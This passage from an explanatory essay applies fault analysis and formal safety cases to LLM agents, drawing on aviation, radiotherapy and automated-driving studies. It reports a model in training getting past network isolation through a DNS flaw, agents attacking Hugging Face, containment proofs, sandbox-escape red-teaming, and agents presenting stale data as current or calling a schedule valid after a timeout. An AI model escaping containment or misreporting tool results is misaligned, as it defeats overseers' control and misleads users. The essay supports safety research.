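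To make design changes quicker to check, the team gave each component a contract stating what it may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. A meter valve's contract guarantees that pressure comes out if and only if there is pressure at the inlet and a command to open. The tool checks each component against its contract, then checks that the contracts together imply the system's safety properties. After a change, proofs about untouched components remain valid. For design 4, all these checks took 31 seconds, compared with 159 for IC3 on the whole model, but for design 1 they took much longer than IC3. Building fault trees from the contracts took only minutes, but the trees can include harmless fault combinations as dangerous ones.

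### Different values for different receivers

A sensor stuck at zero sends the same wrong value to every receiver. A worse fault, such as a damaged transmitter, may produce a signal that one receiver reads as true and another as false. Engineers call this an asymmetric or Byzantine fault. It can defeat redundancy because healthy components then act on different information.

In work for NASA, Stewart, Liu and colleagues added such faults to AADL, a language for describing the hardware and software of aircraft and similar systems (*Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering*, 2021). An engineer attaches the fault to one output, and the tool inserts an extra element into each connection from that output. Each element can independently pass on either the correct value or the faulty one.

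The test case has four computers that send each other their identification numbers. Without an agreement protocol, one asymmetric fault is enough to make them disagree. The protocol adds a second round, in which every computer relays what it received in the first.

Suppose computer D is faulty and sends a different number to each of A, B and C. After the second round, A, B and C hold the same three reports about D, so a common rule gives them the same answer. If D is healthy and C is faulty, A receives D's number from both D and B, which outvotes C's version. With only three computers, A would have two conflicting reports and no way to choose between them.

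The model checker proved that the healthy computers agree when one computer is faulty, and found violations when two are. Both results match the theory that tolerating f such faults takes 3f + 1 computers and f + 1 rounds, so two faults would require seven computers and three rounds. This confirmed that the tool models these faults properly, but revealed nothing new about the protocol.

Stewart and colleagues also rebuilt a model of the wheel brakes, with 141 faults. They checked for the hazard that all wheels brake and lock without a command, allowing a single fault, and found a counterexample in which the brake-pedal sensor reports the opposite of the pedal's position. They replaced the sensor with three sensors and a majority vote, and a second run confirmed that the failure of one sensor no longer caused the hazard. The second run was more valuable than the first, whose result an engineer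 might have suspected from the diagram, because the designers and safety analysts shared one model and could check the change without a separate safety model.

The totals in the same study are harder to trust. It lists 182 minimal cut sets of order one for this hazard, but the model has only 141 faults, so there can be at most 141. For the same requirement in design 4, Bozzano and colleagues found no minimal cut sets of five or fewer faults, although Stewart and colleagues call their model functionally equivalent to the earlier ones. Part of the gap may arise because the NASA analysis lets a component's output take any value once the component violates its contract, which makes more faults look dangerous. The pedal-sensor counterexample is better evidence than the totals because an engineer can replay it step by step.

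The NASA tool can also represent a common cause of several faults, such as an explosion that disables two hydraulic pumps in the same compartment. It included common causes when it checked a property, but not yet when it generated cut sets.

### Moving one function to another computer

A car's defective function can switch off if a driver can take over, but an automated car without a driver has to keep going until it reaches a safe place. In *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, Kölbl and Leue studied a design in which one computer perceives the surroundings and plans a path, while a second does the same as a backup. A selector switches to the backup path if the main one fails. The selector runs on a separate controller built for safety functions in variant 1, and on the backup computer in variant 2.

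The main hazard is that the car stops receiving driving instructions. The analysis took about an hour per variant on a single PC and found 19 causes for variant 1 and 16 for variant 2. Each cause is a shortest ordered sequence of events that leads to the hazard. Variant 2 has fewer causes but is more than 300 times as likely to fail during an hour's drive (4.3 in a million against 1.3 in a hundred million). An undetected error in the backup computer can cause the hazard on its own in variant 2, but must coincide with another failure in variant 1.

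The failure condition that Kölbl and Leue wrote for variant 2 already states that losing the backup computer is sufficient, so the tool did not discover this single point of failure. The calculation shows how much it matters and why better error detection has a limited effect. Kölbl and Leue raised the share of hardware errors that the backup computer detects from 99% to 99.99%, but undetected errors made up less than a quarter of the total risk. Most of the risk came from detected errors passed to the selector, which fails to handle one in ten.

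According to the paper, also raising the share of errors handled from 90% to 99% reduced the total to 5.6 in a hundred million. That figure is probably too low, because the change makes unhandled errors ten times rarer but the reported probability of the corresponding cause falls by a factor of a hundred. With a factor of ten, the total would be about 3.6 in ten million, still well above variant 1.

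They were surprised that the probability of the emergency mode starting but not lasting the required ten seconds was slightly higher in variant 1, the safer design. Variant 2 looks better on this measure because it more often fails without entering emergency mode. These probabilities all depend on assumed failure rates, such as one in ten thousand per hour for an ordinary computer, so the comparison between variants is more useful than either figure.

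### An acknowledgement without a message

Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009), in *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, worked on multi-agent systems in which each agent is a program with a fixed set of states and rules and no language model. Their compiler automatically adds inverted, stuck or random values to a correct model as faults, much like the fault-extension tools in the previous section.

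In the example, a sender has to get one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The property to check is that once the acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. Here, an agent "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent as the current one.

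The compiler injected one fault, which inverts the receiver's record of whether the bit has arrived. The receiver can then acknowledge a bit it never received. The property held in runs without the fault and failed in runs with it. It could fail even while the fault was inactive, because the receiver had already sent a false acknowledgement.

Ezekiel and Lomuscio then checked two forms of recovery: whether the property always becomes true again after a fault, and whether it can ever become true again. Both checks failed, because the sender stops transmitting when it receives an acknowledgement, so a false acknowledgement ends the exchange permanently. They had expected this result, which a careful reader could have worked out from the protocol. They contributed reusable questions that distinguish tolerating a fault from recovering after it, and left combinations of faults to later work.

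### Valves, switches and a short list of failures

In each of these studies, the engineers could say in advance what every modelled part was supposed to do. The meter valve's specification fits on one line, and the protocol's receiver needs four states. The parts could fail in only a few familiar ways, such as a valve sticking open or a bit being inverted. The wheel brakes' 261 fault variables come from only 33 failure modes, repeated across similar components and eight wheels.

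The modelled environments were also small. The A320 model has three flight conditions, and its pilot can only switch two engines and a pump on or off. The protocol's channel can lose messages but not alter them.

The automated car fits this description least well. Its perception software would rely on neural networks, whose behaviour Kölbl and Leue leave out of the analysis. In their model, perception works correctly until a hardware or software fault occurs, and they assume a software fault rate of one in ten thousand per hour. The model does not include the case where the network overlooks a pedestrian while the computer and the program run as built.

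## What can a counterexample, or the lack of one, prove in a safety case?

The model of the automated car left out the errors that a perception network makes while working normally, so searching the model could not have revealed them. The lack of a counterexample therefore needs a further argument before it supports a claim about a real car. A counterexample needs less argument because it is a specific run that anyone can replay, checking at each step whether the real system could do the same.

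Mistakes in the model also affect the two results differently. If the model allows something the real system cannot do, a counterexample may be spurious, but a proof that no run reaches the hazard still holds, because the model includes every run of the real system. If the model leaves out something the real system can do, a counterexample may still be genuine, but a proof does not cover the missing behavior. Engineers who want to claim safety are therefore better off with a model that allows too much.

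### What engineers do with a counterexample

In the original mail agent, the run in which W (the allowlist is too wide) alone leaks a record is enough to refute the claim that no single fault causes the hazard in the model, however many other runs are harmless. It also identifies {W} as a cut set and shows where the record got past the safeguards, which suggests a design change. After such a change, the model checker has to run again, since closing one route may open another.

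Engineers can also turn the run into a test of the real software, a use that Rushby mentions. Testers would set up a copy of the mail agent, put their own website on its allowlist, load an invented customer record, and send the fetch request. Sending that request straight to the tool software is better than waiting for the language model to produce it, because the test concerns the safeguards and the language model might not make the request. If the invented record arrives at the testers' website, the company has evidence about the software it runs. If nothing arrives, the testers have to find out why, because the real system may have a safeguard that the formal model lacks, or the test may not have reproduced the fault.

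Sometimes the engineers conclude that the real system cannot produce the run. The counterexample is then spurious, and it shows where the model and the system differ. Suppose the fetch tool refuses web addresses longer than 100 characters, and that limit is too short to fit a customer record. If the engineers add the limit to the model, the counterexample disappears. But the safety case now depends on the limit, so someone has to check that the tool enforces it and that a record cannot be split across several requests.

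### Which events caused the hazard?

A run may include events that made no difference, such as the approver's lapse on Monday when a record leaves through the fetch tool on Tuesday. The obvious test is to remove one event and see whether the hazard still occurs. It works in this example, because the record still gets out if the approver is attentive but stays inside if the wide allowlist is removed.

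The test fails when a run contains two sufficient causes. Suppose the label is missing, the approver does not read, the allowlist is too wide, and the agent sends the same record out by mail and then by fetch. The record would still leak by mail if the allowlist were narrower, and it would still leak by fetch if the label were correct or the approver were attentive. By this test, none of the three faults caused the leak.

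Causality checking, the method behind Kölbl and Leue's list of causes for the automated car, compares many runs instead of editing one. Roughly, a combination of events counts as a cause if it leads to the hazard, the system can avoid the hazard when the combination is incomplete or happens in a different order, and no smaller combination would be enough. The double leak has two causes by this definition. The first combines the wide allowlist with a fetch request, and the second combines the missing label and the inattentive approver with a mail request. Both include the tool calls, which a cut set leaves out.

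The order of events can also be part of the cause. In the mail gateway example, the record leaks only if the mail goes out with no earlier crash. A causality checker can report this condition, but a cut set cannot express it.

Finding causes this way takes more computation than searching for one counterexample, because the checker also has to examine runs that avoid the hazard. The checker can find only causes that are in the model, so it will miss a shared calendar that the engineers forgot to include.

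### Two controllers and a checker

*A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) includes a small analysis that turns most of its counterexamples into explicit assumptions. The example is a self-checking pair, loosely based on the fuel computers of the Airbus A340-600. Two controllers compute the same command from the same sensor data. A checker passes on the first controller's command and, if the two commands ever differ, raises a flag that stays up. The safety claim is that while the flag is down, the command passed on is the one a fault-free controller would have sent.

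The model uses a placeholder function in place of the actual control laws. The only constraint on this function is that equal inputs give equal outputs, so the results hold for any control laws. A faulty controller may send any command except the correct one.

Rushby first checked whether the flag goes up whenever a controller is in error. The model checker found a one-step counterexample in which both controllers send the same wrong command and the checker comparing them detects no disagreement. The model checker did prove that the flag goes up whenever exactly one controller is in error.

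The next property was the reverse, that a raised flag means a controller is in error. Checking it produced an eight-step counterexample that was hard to interpret, so he asked for the shortest one, which had two steps. It showed that the flag stays up after a temporary error has gone. The mistake was in how he had written the property, not in the design, and the property held once he applied it only to the moment when the flag goes up.

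He then added the part that distributes the sensor data to the two controllers, where asymmetric faults can occur. This produced two more counterexamples. In one, the controllers receive different data, and their errors happen to lead to the same command. In the other, both receive the same wrong data and correctly compute the same wrong command from it.

Three assumptions rule out these runs:

- When both controllers are faulty, their commands differ.
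- When the controllers receive different data, their commands differ.
- When the controllers receive the same data, it is the correct data.

The model checker proved the safety claim under all three assumptions, but removing any one of them produces a counterexample again. The rest of the safety case must therefore justify each assumption. The first requires investigating common causes, such as a shared power supply, which the model does not include. Comparing the controllers' inputs as well as their outputs would address the second. The third requires analyzing the part that distributes the data.

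Rushby calls the three assumptions necessary and sufficient, but they are sufficient only for the faults in his model, which does not include faults in the checker. A broken checker that never raised its flag could let through a wrong command from a single faulty controller, and no run of the model would show this.

### From "no counterexample" to "any single fault"

Suppose the model checker has searched the redesigned mail agent with at most one fault allowed and found no run to the hazard. The company wants to conclude that the real agent tolerates any single fault. It needs six premises:

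1. Whenever the real hazard occurs, the formal condition for it is true in the model.
2. The fault list contains every relevant fault, with every effect the fault can have.
3. The model describes the tools and permissions correctly.
4. The model allows everything that the environment can do.
5. The search covered every run with at most one fault.
6. The running system does nothing that the model excludes.

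If one of these is false, the model checker's proof can be correct and the conclusion still wrong.

A formal condition that is too strict produces unwanted counterexamples, as with the flag that stayed up, and the engineer notices. If the condition is too lax, the analysis produces a proof that nobody has a reason to question. In the mail agent, for example, the variable "out" becomes true only through the mail tool or the fetch tool. If the agent can also write to a calendar that customers can see, a record could leave the company while "out" remains false. Some agent hazards depend on what a text means, which is hard to write as a formal condition.

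According to Rushby, many fault-tolerant systems fail because their components fail in ways that the designers had not assumed, and so had left off the fault list. For a language model, it is not even clear which outputs would count as faults. The word "single" also needs care, because one event can cause several faults. In the redesigned mail agent, one careless data import might strip the labels from old records and reset the allowlist, a common cause that produces a whole cut set.

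The description of tools and permissions can be wrong in small ways. For example, the allowlist in the model either permits or blocks each website, but a real fetch tool might follow a redirect from a permitted site to another one without checking the list again.

Rushby's example for the environment dates from 12 May 1997, when the monitoring system of an American Airlines A300 treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset a data bus. The roll was real, and the pilots lost all their instruments while recovering from a major upset. An analyst who shared the designers' view of what an aircraft can do would have left such a roll out of the model, and the model checker would then have found nothing wrong with the reset. The limits of an agent's environment are harder to define because that environment includes people who choose their words to cause harm.

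The strength of the search premise depends on whether the tool ran a bounded search or produced a proof. Rushby did both on an early version of his model. A search of up to ten cycles took 0.05 seconds and found no counterexample. He took this only as some evidence for the property, and then had the tool prove it by induction, which took 0.06 seconds. In the proof, the tool shows that the first few steps contain no violation, and that whenever that many consecutive steps contain no violation, the next step doesn't either. Together, these rule out a violation in a run of any length.

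For the redesigned mail agent, one step is enough, because each route out needs two faults. A bounded search of ten steps would also have found no counterexample, but the safety case would then have needed a separate reason to ignore longer runs. Such a reason is hard to find for an agent that may make hundreds of tool calls, which is another drawback of that kind of agent.

The last premise can fail even if the engineers described the design perfectly. For example, someone may install a different version of a library, or add a website to the allowlist after the analysis.

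### A radiotherapy machine

A safety case connected such premises to evidence ten years ago. The Clinical Neutron Therapy System at the University of Washington treats tumours with a beam of neutrons and had been in service for more than 30 years without a serious treatment error caused by the machine or its control system. Its engineers were replacing the control software. In *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016) built a safety case for the claim that, during treatment, the beam turns off if any machine setting leaves the prescribed range, unless the operator has overridden the check.

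The formal model describes the relevant parts of the machine, from the control software to the relays that cut the power, and includes the evidence for each part's properties. The evidence is a proof by a specially written verifier for the control software, an automatic analysis of the relay logic for the programmable controller, and a note by an expert who inspected the circuit diagram for the hardwired relays. A program collects these results and searches for a run in which every part has its stated properties but the beam still stays on.

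At first, the search found a counterexample in which the network loses the message to switch the beam off. Nobody had written down the assumption that the network delivers every message. In a conventional safety case, which states each property in a sentence, only an attentive reader would have noticed the omission.

The team bounded the search at ten events, which covers every treatment scenario they knew of. They also checked that the model allowed ordinary treatments, including one in which the beam correctly stays on, because a model with contradictory rules has no runs and therefore satisfies every safety claim. This check belongs in any safety case that relies on the lack of a counterexample, and it takes little extra work.

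The verifier found a safety-critical flaw in how the software compared angles. The gantry, which rotates the beam around the patient, can report angles slightly below 0 and slightly above 360 degrees, so the software was supposed to treat 0 and 360 as equal. Instead, it treated any two angles at the same distance from 180 as equal. If the prescription was for 160 degrees, the beam could turn on at 200. The machine's engineers had noticed this flaw during an early production run, before the researchers completed that part of the safety case, but told them only that a bug involved the gantry angle. The counterexample gave a specific angle and prescription, which led the researchers to the cause, and after the repair the check passed. The result shows that the method could have caught the flaw earlier.

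Another flaw was new to the engineers. The software used a library operation that keeps part of a list, including the last element, according to the documentation. Using this documented behavior, the verifier found a run in which the beam might fail to turn off. However, a bug in the installed version of the library left the last element out, and the control software worked correctly only because of that bug. The counterexample was therefore spurious for the installed system but would have been real after a routine library update, so the engineers now knew that they could not safely upgrade.

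A simpler check of the software's internal references found 59 that pointed to nothing. Most referred to records on another computer, but three came from a misspelled name that would have hidden some error conditions from the operator. The safety case also mistakenly relied on a relay in the programmable controller that does not exist. The researchers discovered this when they tried to connect the property to its evidence and could not find the relay's number.

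The whole case, including the special tools, took 2,700 lines of code, and a laptop could check it in less than an hour. For an expert's note, though, the program checks only that the note is present, so a human reader still has to judge whether the expert was right.

### What logic leaves to people

Rushby draws the same distinction in his 2010 paper, which puts the top level of his control-system example into formal logic. Logic can settle whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the list of hazards is complete or whether a document is good enough. Reviewers make those judgements and enter each one as an axiom. The theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, then derives the conclusion and lists every judgement it used. In his example, these include the judgements that the safety claim suits the system, that the analysts have found all the hazards,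 and that the fault trees support the stated probabilities.

Safety engineers also have a name for recorded reasons to doubt a claim, which is defeaters. A defeater may concern the claim itself, the evidence for it, or the step from one to the other. The safety case keeps each one on record together with the answer to it. For the claim that no single fault makes the mail agent leak a record, the entries might look like this:

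| Defeater | What it calls into doubt | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| In one run, fault W alone leaks a record | the claim | change the design and repeat the search |
| The search stopped after two steps | the evidence | prove the claim for runs of any length |
| Staff can edit the allowlist after the analysis | the step from the model to the real agent | repeat the analysis before each edit takes effect |

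Only the first entry is a counterexample. It is harder to dismiss than a general worry because a reviewer can replay it, and engineers can rerun the model checker after a design change to see whether it is gone. If they decide that the counterexample is spurious, they should also record their reason, because the safety case then depends on it. The other two entries had to come from a person, as do most doubts about the six premises.

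Some proponents of safety cases prefer the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument to classical logic, partly because it stresses justification and has a place for rebuttals. Rushby thinks Toulmin's account is better suited to morals or aesthetics, where reasonable people can disagree. A safety case rests on agreed evidence about a designed object, so he expects reasonable people to accept its conclusion if the argument is sound. He would still like to find a place for rebuttals in formal safety cases.

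A common objection is that formal proof creates false confidence. A manager who reads that a property has been "proved" may stop asking what the proof assumed. An experienced practitioner told Rushby he feared that, without a strong safety culture, regulators would accept almost any safety case after probing some minor details. A formal proof contains many such details. Engineers can also obtain a proof by adding assumptions until no counterexamples remain. Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They see a related worry in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's complaint that safety cases are bad for how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

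Rushby replies that informal arguments have the same weaknesses, but they are harder to see. He doubts that a human reviewer would notice if someone made a small change to a sound safety case that invalidated it. Other researchers had found flawed reasoning in several published cases. If a program checks the logic, experts have more time to examine the premises, which engineers must write down for the proof. The radiotherapy work supports him on this point, because the missing network premise and the nonexistent relay were both found this way.

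The reply is less convincing about what people do with a finished proof. The radiotherapy study did not measure whether reviewers used the time they saved to examine the premises. Rushby did not know whether faulty logic was a serious threat to real safety cases, and he considered experiments on the benefits of formalization the most important future task.

### OpenAI's claim about a single compromise

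OpenAI stated a design goal in August 2026 that is also a claim about single faults. The goal was that the compromise of any one workload (a computing job, such as a training run) or supporting service should not by itself allow unauthorized access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI stated it after an incident in July in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

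The claim raises the same six questions as the one about the mail agent:

- "Unauthorized access" needs an exact meaning. A computer that looks up a website's address sends the site's name to other computers, and that name can carry data.
- A compromise is only one kind of fault. An administrator's wrong setting can open the same path without anyone breaking in.
- OpenAI reports that it removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, but a reviewer would need to know which ones remain.
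- The environment includes capable models that may attack the controls from inside.
- OpenAI is investing in automated tests that use its own models to simulate attacks. Such tests sample the possible attacks and do not exhaust them.
- When OpenAI published the claim, it had only started to implement the new requirements, and many workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment.

The August post is evidence of a design goal, but it contains no fault list, formal model or test results, so a reviewer can learn little from it about whether the controls achieve that goal.

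A month later, on 20 September, a model in training got past the network isolation and gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The model exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

This may refute the August claim. If the new controls already covered the training run, a wrong setting seems to have been enough to defeat them, and the claim survives only if "compromise" excludes wrong settings. Anyone writing a safety case with that exclusion would have to state it, because readers would naturally expect the claim to cover wrong settings. If the new controls did not yet cover the run, the incident is no evidence against their design, but it shows how little we can infer about the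 systems in use from a claim about a design.

On 29 September, OpenAI published a set of practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. As The Indian Express reported, the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how difficult it is to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices. They ask developers to:

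- attack their own sandboxes, infrastructure and network boundaries repeatedly, using versions of the model that is in training;
- attack every service that the model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of the internet;
- keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can later alter;
- monitor the agents live, with an alarm that pauses a run automatically before it does harm.

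These requests are relevant to several of the premises. A list of every service the model could access is a first step toward describing the tools, and unalterable records help establish what the running system did. A successful attack is a counterexample that cannot be spurious, because it happened on the real system. Unsuccessful attacks are weaker evidence than a completed search that finds no counterexample, and the reported practices do not require an exhaustive search.

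By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes continuous tests in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public. It describes its layers of protection more cautiously than it did in August. If one layer fails, the others are meant to help prevent harm, limit it, or raise an alarm. This is a weaker claim than tolerance of any single fault, because an alarm may come after the hazard has occurred. A new control has a similar limitation. According to IT之家, it can stop a research workload's further model output within 35 seconds of an order, which limits the damage, but a secret can leak sooner.

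### The critique from safety engineering

In March 2026, before any of these announcements, Feakins and colleagues criticized the way AI researchers use safety cases. In their view, the typical AI safety case argues at the end of development that testers found nothing wrong, whereas safety engineers argue from decisions made throughout a system's life. An aircraft engine is acceptable because its designers made choices that reduce the chance of harm, and the bird-strike test is only one step in the argument.

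A safety case consisting of unsuccessful attacks on a finished sandbox would have the weakness Feakins and colleagues describe. Fault analysis can avoid this weakness because engineers can run it on a design before anyone builds the system, as in the study of aircraft brakes. OpenAI's reviews at each stage also answer part of the criticism. But the September practices cover only one stage of training, and Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for separate stages because decisions at one stage affect the others.

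They also examine a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Citing a model checker's report as evidence that an agent is safe, without stating the six premises, would be the same mistake.

Their own example covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to behave well while it pursues hidden aims. For each danger, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The example illustrates the form of an argument but does not show that any existing model is safe.

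Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be hard to apply to large neural networks, since people have long doubted that they are practical even for more modest software. This is a strong objection to trying to prove what a language model will write, but a weaker one to the mail-agent analysis, which examines only the software around the model. Similarly, the radiotherapy team could not look inside the computers from the machine's original vendor, so they stated what those computers had to do and relied on documents and expert review for evidence. The mail-agent analysis requires even less of the language model because it assumes nothing about which calls the model will request, but its conclusion then depends entirely on the tools, the permissions and the people who maintain them.

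## What counts as a fault when one component is a language model?

The mail agent's fault list contains a missing label (L), an inattentive approver (A) and a wide allowlist (W), but no fault in the language model. Including one would have been difficult, because a fault is a departure from specified behaviour and nobody has completely specified what a language model should do with every text it might receive.

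Developers publish partial specifications in ordinary prose. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five broke the specification on the same scenario 5 to 13 times as often when language models gave widely differing answers to that scenario. In some of these scenarios, two of the specification's principles directly conflicted. Three leading models agreed only moderately when judging whether answers complied, whereas engineers rarely disagree about whether a valve meets its specification.

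An obvious rule for tool calls is that the model should request only those that serve the user's objective. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses this as a function that takes a call, the history so far and the objective, and returns 1 if the call serves the objective and 0 otherwise. But the function is an oracle, so the definition assumes a correct answer without giving a way to compute it. Real defences approximate the answer with rules of thumb or another learned model, and these can be wrong too.

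An agent's normal behaviour can vary between runs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks. With all tools working, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Engineers can write a nominal model of a relay and treat any departure from it as a fault, but a single clean run of an agent cannot serve as a nominal model.

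An analyst can list specific ways the language model might fail, assume it can do anything its interface permits, or treat all its unwanted behaviour as one fault. The choice affects which fault combinations appear in the results, and it can hide a single point of failure.

### A list of failure modes

The option closest to failure mode and effects analysis is to list specific ways the language model fails, such as inventing a result after a tool times out, and give each one a fault variable. Tests on running agents can identify these failures.

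*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a workbench for such tests. It first runs an agent on a task with working tools and records every tool reply. It then repeats the task with one reply altered and the rest unchanged, so the altered reply probably explains any change in the agent's behaviour. There are 12 kinds of alteration, with ten scenarios each. These are faults in the tools, but each kind comes with a pass criterion for the agent. For example, the agent must acknowledge a timeout and not make up the missing value. The 12 criteria amount to a small specification for the agent, and each way of breaking one is a failure mode.

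Mazumder and Lia tested five configurations, including one model under two control programs:

| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Passed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple tool calling | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, alternating reasoning and action | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
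| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on bad data, meaning tool replies that are outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty but come with no error message. In one scenario, the user asks for the current population of India, and the altered tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of the 2024 figure of 1.43 billion. Three of the five agents presented the old number as current, although the tool's reply included the year. Llama also failed more obviously, reporting that a schedule was valid after the tool for checking schedules timed out.

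A wrapper that repeats failed calls raised the number of timeout scenarios Llama passed from three out of ten to all ten. No wrapper helped much with stale data, where Llama still passed only three or four. With all the wrappers on, Llama passed only six of the timeout scenarios, so safeguards can interfere with each other.

Kraishan found the same weakness in a larger experiment of 1,920 trials. The agents treated a tool's reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials where it contained an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where it contained a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts did. Telling the agent to check every result made no measurable difference in the one model family where Kraishan tried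 it.

These results show an analyst which tool faults a language model cannot be relied on to catch. If the hazard is that a user receives an outdated figure presented as current, one stale reply from a tool is enough to cause it, and the analysis should not count the language model as a second safeguard.

However, such results have gaps as a fault list for a safety case. Mazumder and Lia altered one reply at a time, so they did not test combinations. They wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise reading the findings as a hypothesis. The entries in such a list may also be unstable. Of ten scenarios with off-topic answers, Llama passed one in the main comparison but three in the baseline for the wrapper tests.

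Failure modes missing from the list are a more serious problem. Suppose the only one the company lists for its mail agent is that the model invents an address when the lookup of a colleague's address times out. A record then leaks only if the lookup times out (T), the model invents an outside address (I), the label is missing (L) and the approver doesn't read (A). The minimal cut set is {T, I, L, A}, of order four. The list doesn't include the model putting a record into a web address, so the analysis misses the fetch route and its single point of failure, W. A longer list would help, but without a specification, nobody can show that the list is complete.

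### Letting the model request anything

The original analysis of the mail agent avoided the list by making the arbitrary-output assumption, under which the language model may emit any tool call its interface allows and none of these calls counts as a fault. This is called "havoc" in program verification.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) turned this idea into a theorem about agent frameworks, the programs that run the loop between a language model and its tools. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represented the language model as a procedure with no body and a declared return type, "Action", which lists what the framework lets the agent do. Nothing else about the procedure is specified, so the checker has to consider every value of that type.

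At each step, the framework is in a state s, the language model supplies an action a, and the framework produces a boundary event e and moves to state s′. A boundary event is an effect on the outside world, or "no effect" if the framework refuses the action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if the step is permitted. For the mail agent, the policy might forbid any event that sends a customer record to an outsider.

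The theorem concerns two descriptions of the framework, a short abstract one that states the rules and a concrete one that describes how the program operates. It has two assumptions:

1. The abstract description satisfies its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The concrete description refines the abstract one. Their starting states correspond. From corresponding states, the abstract description can match every concrete step with a step that has the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

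Every step of every concrete run therefore satisfies the concrete policy. The proof takes an arbitrary concrete run and uses the same actions to build an abstract run step by step. The first assumption implies that the abstract run is safe, and the second implies that the concrete run is then safe too. The proof does not depend on how the language model chose the actions.

To apply the theorem to a running agent, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every external effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. If the mail agent could also run its own code, it might open a network connection directly and send out a record without contradicting the theorem. A flaw in the operating system could also let a record bypass the interface, so they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. In OpenAI's September incident,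 a model in training got out through a DNS flaw, a path that a list of the agent's tools would probably not have included.

For calls that pass through the interface, a guarantee enforced there doesn't weaken as models become more capable, unlike one based on training. But a more capable model is more likely to find a path around the interface, so a gap that was harmless with an earlier model may matter after an upgrade.

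#### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, through an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that, in runs of any length, the agent reads only files under its workspace folder, calls only tools on an allowlist, and stops within a fixed number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program and then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

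These properties would not protect the mail agent. Its mail and fetch tools would both be on the allowlist, and the second property concerns which tool the agent calls, not the call's contents. The theorem allows a stricter policy that also examines those contents, but someone has to write it. A tool that runs arbitrary commands is worse, because that single permitted action can do almost anything.

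Even the file property is weaker than it sounds, because in the published proof it only requires the path to begin with the name of the workspace folder. The path "/workspace/../secrets" begins that way but leads outside the folder, because two dots mean "go up one folder". Other code has to resolve such paths before the check.

Language models wrote much of the specification and the proofs. The proof checker can reject a faulty proof but cannot check whether the specification expresses what its authors wanted. In a second test, for example, the agent was allowed to read only certain documents, but the specification template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. In one variant of the process, the language model left the tool-call field empty. The proof succeeded because "every tool call in the record is allowed" is trivially true of an empty record. It also passed three automatic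 quality checks, even though nothing in it restricted which documents the agent could read.

Mistakes of this kind are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

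#### What arbitrary output cannot express

Moon and Varshney exclude properties that depend on what a text means, such as truthfulness and non-deception. Their policies can refer to an action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system. A policy can stop the calendar assistant from sending any mail after it has read the user's events, but it cannot allow a polite explanation to Bob while forbidding one that reveals a diagnosis.

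Kraishan's trials show how much harm such a policy can miss. Agents overlooked the plausible wrong value in 41% of trials, yet the environment ended in the same state as in a clean run about as often as usual (60.4% against 63.3%). A wrong value that an agent only reads changes what the agent tells the user but not the files or bookings.

Assuming that the model may do anything also makes the analysis of omissions trivial. Doshi and colleagues require the calendar assistant to notify every attendee after it moves a meeting. Under this assumption the model may never send the notice, so the hazard "Bob doesn't know that the meeting has moved" is always reachable without a fault. A program that filters the model's calls can block all other requests until the notice goes out, but it cannot make the model write the notice. It is safer to have the tool that moves the meeting send the notice.

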